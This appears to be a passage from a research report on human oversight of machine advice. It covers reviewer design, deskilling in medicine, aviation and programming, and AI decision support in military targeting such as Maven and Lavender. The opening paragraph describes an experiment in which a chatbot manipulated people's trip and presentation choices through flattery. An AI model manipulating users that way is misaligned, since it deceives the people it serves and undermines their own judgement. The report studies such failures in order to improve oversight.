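Making people write something can also fail. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices, for example through flattery. People followed its suggestions 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% with a brief warning at the right moment. The warning had no detectable benefit when people also had to write a reply to it. The researchers suggest that writing competed for the attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message. But with only 30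 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

A required step can become a habit with daily use. An official who must tick "I have reviewed the evidence" 200 times a day will soon tick it without thinking, leaving the institution with a record of reviews that never happened. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns that even the reminder it found helpful might lose its effect as people get used to it. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing steps made automation bias worse and doctors stopped paying attention to frequent alerts.

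Some irritation may be worth accepting. In the meal experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an employer that picks the most popular design may catch fewer errors. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM thinks professionals may tolerate such steps in medicine and law, but says people usually abandon demanding systems in routine decisions. A benefits official who has to use such a system can still click through it without thinking. Employers therefore have reason to save demanding steps for cases where stopping to think is most likely to change the decision.

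### Whether a second person checks the case

If two reviewers each catch 60% of the machine's errors independently, the first misses 40% and the second misses 40% of those, so 16% escape both. If the second reviewer copies the first, 40% escape, the same as with one reviewer. If the second reviewer copies the first in half the cases and judges independently in the rest, 28% escape.

Hiding the first verdict prevents copying, but it doesn't make two reviewers fully independent, because both may find the same errors hard to spot. Suppose half of the machine's errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy error and a 30% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer catches 60% on average, so two fully independent reviewers would together miss 16%. But these two miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall.

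The rule for settling disagreements also matters. The following table is for a hypothetical machine that makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases. Each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, wrongly overturns 3% of correct recommendations, and takes ten minutes per review.

| Arrangement | Machine's errors left | Correct answers overturned | Total errors | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
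| One reviewer | 16 | 29 | 45 | 167 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 6 | 57 | 63 | 333 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 14 | 3 | 17 | 346 |

Letting either reviewer overturn the machine catches the most errors but also overturns the most correct answers. This could still be the best rule if missing an illness is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test. A third reviewer prevents most of the false overturns and is needed in only about 75 cases. These figures are optimistic because real reviewers often make the same mistakes, but the ranking of the rules by total errors would probably stay the same with some overlap.

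Second readers who can see the first reader's marks catch some errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, they found 20 of 52 cancers that the first reader had missed and removed 193 of 394 false alarms. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found and added 55 false alarms. In total, they corrected 213 errors and introduced 68. They corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI system, which is easy to tell them. Every second reader saw the marks, so the study can't show how many more errors an independent reading would have caught.

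Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement that uses the machine as one of the independent judges. A person and an AI system each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers simulated this with existing human and AI judgements and compared its accuracy with that of people who had received AI advice. The independent arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

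However, independent judgement did not catch more of the AI's errors. It was 10.4 points more accurate than taking the AI's advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On these figures, its advantage would disappear if errors did about three times as much harm when the AI was wrong as when it was right. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent rare, dangerous machine errors might therefore do better with another design.

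It also needs more staff. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases (22% to 49%, depending on the dataset). At ten minutes per case, the first review of 1,000 cases would take 21 shifts, and settling the disagreements would add about seven more, or 55 hours. An institution could have its most experienced staff settle them, since a skilled tiebreaker improved accuracy considerably.

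Extra reviewers don't help with mistakes they share with the machine, such as errors caused by the out-of-date medical records described earlier. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, makes the same point about using human readers to settle disagreements with an AI system. When a case depends on a single record, calling the patient or the pharmacy may catch more errors than paying another doctor to read the file. One person could make 50 ten-minute calls in just over eight hours.

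## Keeping the skill to work without the machine

A reviewer can answer before seeing the machine's recommendation only if they can still reach an answer alone. Working with an aid can erode that ability. This loss, called deskilling, also leaves people unprepared when the machine stops working.

People use the word "deskilling" for several different problems. An experienced doctor may get worse at finding tumours after years of letting software find them. This doctor needs to practise without the software. A trainee who has always had the software may never learn to find tumours. The trainee needs to learn the skill before getting the software, or to use it in a way that still requires thought. A doctor who could still find tumours alone may stop trusting their own judgement and defer to the software or give up. This doctor needs to find out how well they do without it.

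### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done while it was off with those from the three months before it was introduced.

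The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, but doctors found too few for this to be very reassuring.

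Other changes at the same time may have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with the software. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could happen if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

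In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* listed seasonal variation as another possible cause and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians.

The results with the software on are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software arrived. A change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without the software. But so would less careful use of the camera, because the software can only mark growths that the doctor brings into view.

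If deskilling caused the fall, trials may exaggerate the benefits of such software. Detection with the software was 2.9 points higher than in unaided work during the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in unaided work before the software arrived.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to the software. But doctors with that much experience are also unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. The researchers' explanation is that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is a lapse of attention, and more practice might not fix it.

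### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

Two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less well-tested measure than adenoma detection.

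| Share of patients with a growth found | Before the software | With the software | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final unaided results were about the same as their first. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage, but the confidence interval for their final results includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss.

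Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. This would not help a hospital much if its software failed one morning, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

But the Japanese study does not fit this explanation well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that installed software in half of its examination rooms, so aided and unaided work continued side by side for three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53, far more than in the other two studies. The study was not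 randomised, though, and three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

The Polish result is therefore a warning that nobody has yet confirmed. Researchers could test it better by giving the software to a random half of a group of doctors and later measuring how well all of them work without it.

### Flying by hand and thinking for oneself

Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade much faster than others. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at thinking tasks such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position.

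Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Only two ever practised with all the automation off, yet the group's ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the task without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they made mistakes when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next, tasks Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

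The researchers also disabled some cockpit warnings and made instruments fail. When they blocked the airspeed system, every pilot noticed something was wrong, and 15 of the 16 eventually diagnosed the problem. But 15 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

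These results don't prove that automation caused the errors. The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. The test was also harder than a real flight in one respect, because the copilot had been told not to offer advice. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This could mean that people keep their skills by following what the automation does, or that inattentive pilots make more errors however they fly.

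In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, while the captain was resting. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly the aircraft by hand without warning, at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

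The crew's greater difficulty in the accident was understanding what the aircraft was doing, since lowering the nose takes little dexterity. French investigators also found that the copilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. Although the accident is often used as an example of pilots losing their manual skills, at least part of the problem was therefore a skill they had never learned, which they could not have gained by practising what they already knew.

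### Learning a skill with AI help

Experiments on learning with AI have found both harm and benefit. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work.

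Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In three of them, programmers asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, they left more of the work to the assistant, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. But each pattern describes only a few people. They also chose how to use the assistant, and more capable programmers may have asked better questions.

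In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 for most of the problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. In the second, better-controlled experiment, with 585 people, the group that lost GPT-5 solved 71% of those three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. Within the GPT-5 group, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%.

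Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. People who worked alone had more practice, which probably explains part of the gap. People who had mainly asked for answers also skipped more of the final problems (13%, compared with 7% for people without AI), so some may have given up on problems they could have solved. Of these findings, the skipping comes closest to showing a loss of confidence, but it isn't a measure of confidence. People also had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

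In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, students who studied with AI did better on a later test without it, gaining about a quarter more from the session than other students. A smaller advantage remained a week later. The students with AI were more likely to break the test's rules, which may have inflated their first scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI help often improves immediate performance but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and that the outcome varies substantially with how the interaction is designed.

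### What practice and testing can do

The most obvious remedy is to schedule work without the machine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended regular periods with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. They did not test either proposal, and turning off useful software can harm patients. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that such software raised adenoma detection in US veterans' hospitals, although a quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed there worried about relying on it too much.

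Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. As a rough estimate, if doctors examined 50 of every 1,000 patients without AI for practice, they would find adenomas in about four fewer patients (50 × 0.081 = 4.05). If this practice fully prevented a six-point fall in unaided detection, the software would have to be unavailable for about 68 of every 1,000 patients to make up for those four (4.05 / 0.06).

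Few hospitals would tolerate software that failed so often, so it is hard to justify unaided practice on patients only as preparation for breakdowns. The case is stronger if unaided skill also helps doctors while the software is running. This is likely, since the most experienced radiologists in the wrong-advice trials were the best at resisting false suggestions. Doctors who gain little from the software, like the experienced ones in Norway, also give up less by practicing without it.

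Simulators avoid this drawback, but people have to practise the right skills. In Casner's study, pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A useful session would therefore include faults that participants don't expect and have to diagnose themselves. For pilots, turning off only the autopilot is probably not enough, because another system still tells them how to move the controls.

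Some indirect evidence supports training people before they get the aid. Casner and colleagues stress that hand control lasts only if pilots learn it well at first, and warn that their results may not apply to pilots trained with less manual flying. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, which may be why the software did them no lasting harm. Neither study compared people who got the aid early with people who got it late. If trainees must use the aid before they have learned the skill, it can give hints instead of answers. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which GPT-4 made school students worse at unaided mathematics, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

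Periodic unaided tests are needed to find out whether any of this works. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that when people used AI to solve logic puzzles, their scores overestimated how well they would later do without it. A hospital that records only aided results could therefore miss a decline in skill. Seeing their test scores may also help people who underestimate themselves, as participants in the reminder experiments tended to do.

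Tests without AI might also change how people practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement, except among those linked to teams for major contests that ban AI. Preparing for these contests may have encouraged programmers to use AI as a teacher, but the paper favours the explanation that the contests select people who already use AI well.

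### When a skill can be allowed to lapse

Keeping every old skill would waste time that people could spend on better ones. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who no longer have to watch every frame for growths can concentrate on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about any they find. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre describes one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified" and the other as the concern that a biased AI without supervision could make mistakes on a massive scale.

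An institution can safely let a skill lapse if the machine is dependable and people can detect its failures without that skill. Blood cell counting nearly meets both conditions. A laboratory can regularly run samples with known counts through its analyser, so a technician who cannot count cells under a microscope can still tell when the results are wrong.

Colonoscopy software meets the condition only in part. If the screen goes blank, anyone can see it, and the hospital can postpone the examination. But if the software misses a growth that looks unlike those it was trained on, only someone who can recognise the growth will know it was missed. A hospital could have only a few specialists keep this skill and review recordings of the other doctors' examinations, though this would reveal a fault only after some patients had gone home.

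Detecting the failure is also not enough if someone must take over immediately. The crew of Air France 447 knew within seconds that the autopilot had disconnected, but they could not stop the aircraft to find someone who knew what to do. In work like this, either a second system must be able to take over safely or the people present must keep the skill, however rarely they use it.

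## Machine advice in military targeting

Officers who choose targets with the help of software may get less warning of a failure than an airline crew whose autopilot disconnects, because a wrong recommendation can look just like a right one. Critics often predict that these officers will approve whatever the software suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, argues that human supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Experiments with soldiers and cadets have found less deference than these critics predict, but the experiments leave out much of what makes targeting difficult.

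### From finding a target to assessing the damage

Targeting procedures differ between armed forces, but they generally include the six steps in the table below. The best-known software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to detect people and vehicles in drone footage. The system combines that footage with radar, satellite images and written reports.

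| Step | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a possible target | Detect objects in video and images, and match them with other reports | Decide where to look and which kinds of object matter |
| Checking it | Gather images, reports and records of movements in one place | Judge what the object is, who uses it and whether civilians are nearby |
| Legal review | Display the evidence and any known civilian sites | Judge whether the attack would be lawful |
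| Choosing a weapon | Suggest which available units and weapons suit the target | Weigh the chance of success against the expected harm to civilians |
| Approval | Present the request, then write and send the orders | Decide whether to strike |
| Assessing the damage | Help compare images from before and after | Judge what the strike hit and whether to repeat it |

Software can also speed up the whole sequence. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US military normally needs 72 hours to plan a day's air missions, and argues that software could greatly shorten this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect getting the data to be harder than writing the software, because many units keep it in their own spreadsheets and slides.

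Mistakes at the first steps in targeting carry through to the rest, as on the hospital ward described earlier. A lawyer can read a file carefully and still approve an attack on the wrong building if the file relies on an old record, a possibility at issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that building AI into targeting may limit or exclude human involvement in decisions that matter legally.

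Detecting an object is also much easier than knowing what it is. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that friends were driving him home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was about who was in the vehicle, which Maven's detection could not establish.

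Damage assessment often misses mistakes in identifying targets. Images taken after a strike can show that a building has collapsed, but they seldom show who was inside. An analyst who mistook a family home for a command post may therefore see the strike recorded as a success.

People made serious targeting mistakes long before they had Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A fair test of targeting software would compare its results with those of people working without it, but armed forces rarely publish the figures needed.

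### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The most widely repeated claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do targeting work that used to take 2,000. The comparison comes from CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. The 2,000 people supported the team that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the study, that team is commonly considered the most efficient in US military history. The 20 people worked for the corps in 2022.

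This comparison covers only staffing. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says the corps achieved its result in exercises, where nobody was firing back and no real civilians were at risk. Computers and communications had also improved a great deal in the 19 years between the two cases. Maven probably saves a lot of work, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving comes from Maven or whether the smaller team made more mistakes.

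The corps hoped to go much faster. The ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people split these decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. According to a Georgia Tech article (2026), the military combined Maven with Anthropic's AI model Claude to help prioritize targets. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how much attention each target got, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them long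 before the war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, wrote during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But at a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

A former Israeli military leader quoted by the NZ Herald said that image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes. A commander could use the saved time to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets, depending on orders and priorities.

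### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation of Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. According to its sources in Israeli intelligence, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war, and officers sometimes approved a target in about 20 seconds, mainly by checking that the person was a man. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises other claims in the investigation, including that the military disregarded a false positive rate of 10% and intentionally bombed alleged militants in their homes.

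If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. Reviewing each person for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing each person for ten minutes would take about 771 shifts, which a team of 50 could finish in 16 days. If the account is accurate, longer reviews were possible, but they would have delayed strikes or needed more staff.

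The Israeli military denied the account, telling the *Guardian* that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The NZ Herald later reported that Lavender gave each person a percentage score for how likely they were to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the military's description.

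Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the system would be no safer, but the fault would lie in the targeting rule, and an analyst who trusted machines less could do little about it. A commander who lowers the required score gets a longer list of targets with a larger share of innocent people on it, even if every analyst follows the rules.

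Even if the reviews were as short as +972 reported, deference to the machine may not be the main reason. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Training people to question software might reduce automation bias, but would not help much with the other two.

### Errors in opposite directions

Two earlier disasters show why telling crews to trust machines less is not a complete solution. Both involved air-defence systems from the 1980s that could fire automatically if their operators allowed it.

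In July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation described the mistake more narrowly, as a misreading of Aegis's data. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and took it for a fighter. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time.

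The Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 made the opposite mistake when they shot down the British Tornado and the US Navy F-18 described earlier. Horowitz and Kahn report that the shootdowns killed three people and resulted partly from failures in the automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemies, and partly from an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

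In this report's terms, the *Vincennes* crew made a false overturn and the Patriot crews made a commission error. Training that made crews more suspicious of machines might have saved the aircrews in Iraq but would not have helped the passengers of Flight 655. Making the evidence easier to read could have helped in both cases. A display that clearly showed the airliner was climbing would have contradicted what the crew believed, and a Patriot display that showed why the computer had classified an aircraft as a missile would have let its operators check the classification.

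### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested how soldiers respond to targeting software. They built a close replica of a real system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was especially clear when the strike was likely to do a lot of harm to civilians and their property.

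The gap disappeared when participants got more detail about the intelligence. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each scenario. The researchers found no automation bias in either experiment. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says this is a single study with clear limitations, but objects that scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence.

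The result is good evidence that these soldiers did not trust software more than people, but weaker evidence that they would catch the software's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 70% of those that software recommends, when only half of each are justified. They trust the software less than the analysts, but still trust both too much. The extra detail may have helped participants judge the evidence, or it may only have made the software more persuasive, as explanations did in several of the experiments described earlier.

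Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. Cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

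On the easier questions, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the public. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill. The adjustment for skill matters because cadets answered 77% of practice questions correctly, while the public answered 52% correctly, barely better than guessing.

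The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. It concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, but this is doubtful. The paper counts people as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer, and says it included only trials in which the AI had contradicted that answer. But each cadet had five easy questions and a four in nine chance of AI advice on each, which makes about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The AI should have contradicted the cadet in only about half of these, so the reported total of 516 such trials is much too high. The figures for aversion therefore probably include many people who had no reason to switch, because their first answer was right and the AI's advice matched it. The comparison between cadets and the public on wrong advice is less affected, because the same method was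 used for both.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in real life if the description were accurate. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right, so the result also suggests that an army could make its officers too trusting by overstating how well it had tested a system.

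Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' advantage may come from their training, but they did not test this. The public respondents came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment, which supplied the public sample, involved 9,000 adults. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little background and levelled off among those with the most. If background causes this pattern, a brief introduction to AI might make new officers more likely to defer to it, and only deeper training would correct this. But the experiment didn't train anyone, and people with more background in AI may differ in other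 ways. It also included few experts, since only 25 participants answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

Another experiment found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed volunteers a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. Participants then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it as an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed most of their decisions and became much less accurate as a result.

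### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. In Holbrook's experiment, the mark had disappeared before the robot spoke, so participants could check its advice only against a hazy memory. Following a robot that seemed competent was not unreasonable. On the easier aircraft questions, participants could compare the picture with a guide, and most kept their answer when the advice was wrong. In *Black Box Warfare*, participants faced a moral choice about a strike, and objecting to software may have been a way to express unease about killing civilians.

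Real targeting includes all of these situations. An analyst looking at a clear image of a tank can check the software's label, but one looking at a blurred figure on a roof may have to trust it. These findings suggest that officers are most likely to defer at the early steps, where the evidence is hardest to interpret, and most likely to resist at approval, where they have to confront the expected deaths. That would be a problem because the officer who approves the strike depends on the earlier identification.

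The experiments also provide little evidence about complacency, which appeared in the flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues only after about 20 minutes and only when participants had competing tasks. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants had nothing else to do. They also received wrong advice about half the time, whereas an officer may see hundreds of sound recommendations before a bad one. A survey like this can show whether people follow advice they have just read, but not whether they would still read it carefully weeks into a war.

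It can't measure omission errors either, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, and these may be the more dangerous kind in targeting. If software fails to flag that a clinic has opened next to a warehouse, an officer has no wrong recommendation to reject, and someone has to think to look for the clinic.

Defense One (2026) reports that the West Point researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle would make soldiers trust faulty advice. The time limits created some pressure, but the cadets were in no danger, and they earned a small course bonus for completing the survey regardless of their answers. The time limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzles did not increase deference, so the pressure of battle might not either. But it could still lead officers who reject wrong advice to attack a different wrong target.

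Asking officers for their opinions reveals even less about what they would do. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. An officer may distrust AI and still approve its recommendations if a superior expects 50 targets by morning. This gap between opinion and behavior could also explain why Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were wary of software while +972's sources described approvals that took seconds. A better test would plant known errors in a long exercise, with normal duties and real commanders, and count how many the staff caught.

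### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Records of real strikes are less artificial than surveys, but they make it harder to identify causes. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), written for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, Shabibi analyzes US strikes in Somalia. Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures.

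| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. These numbers are small, so a few especially deadly strikes could have changed the average considerably.

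The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the new standard was "reasonable certainty". The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reported that US forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person had to be a threat to the United States. Bot Mutiny adds that officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors.

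Even without AI, each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians. The timing suggests that they had an effect. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, and Amnesty counted 34 between the new designation and the end of the year. If Amnesty and Airwars counted in similar ways, strikes ran at about 23 a year before the rules changed, 45 a year between then and Maven's arrival, and 77 a year afterwards. Maven can't have caused the first increase. It might have caused the second, but that could also be a delayed effect of the looser rules.

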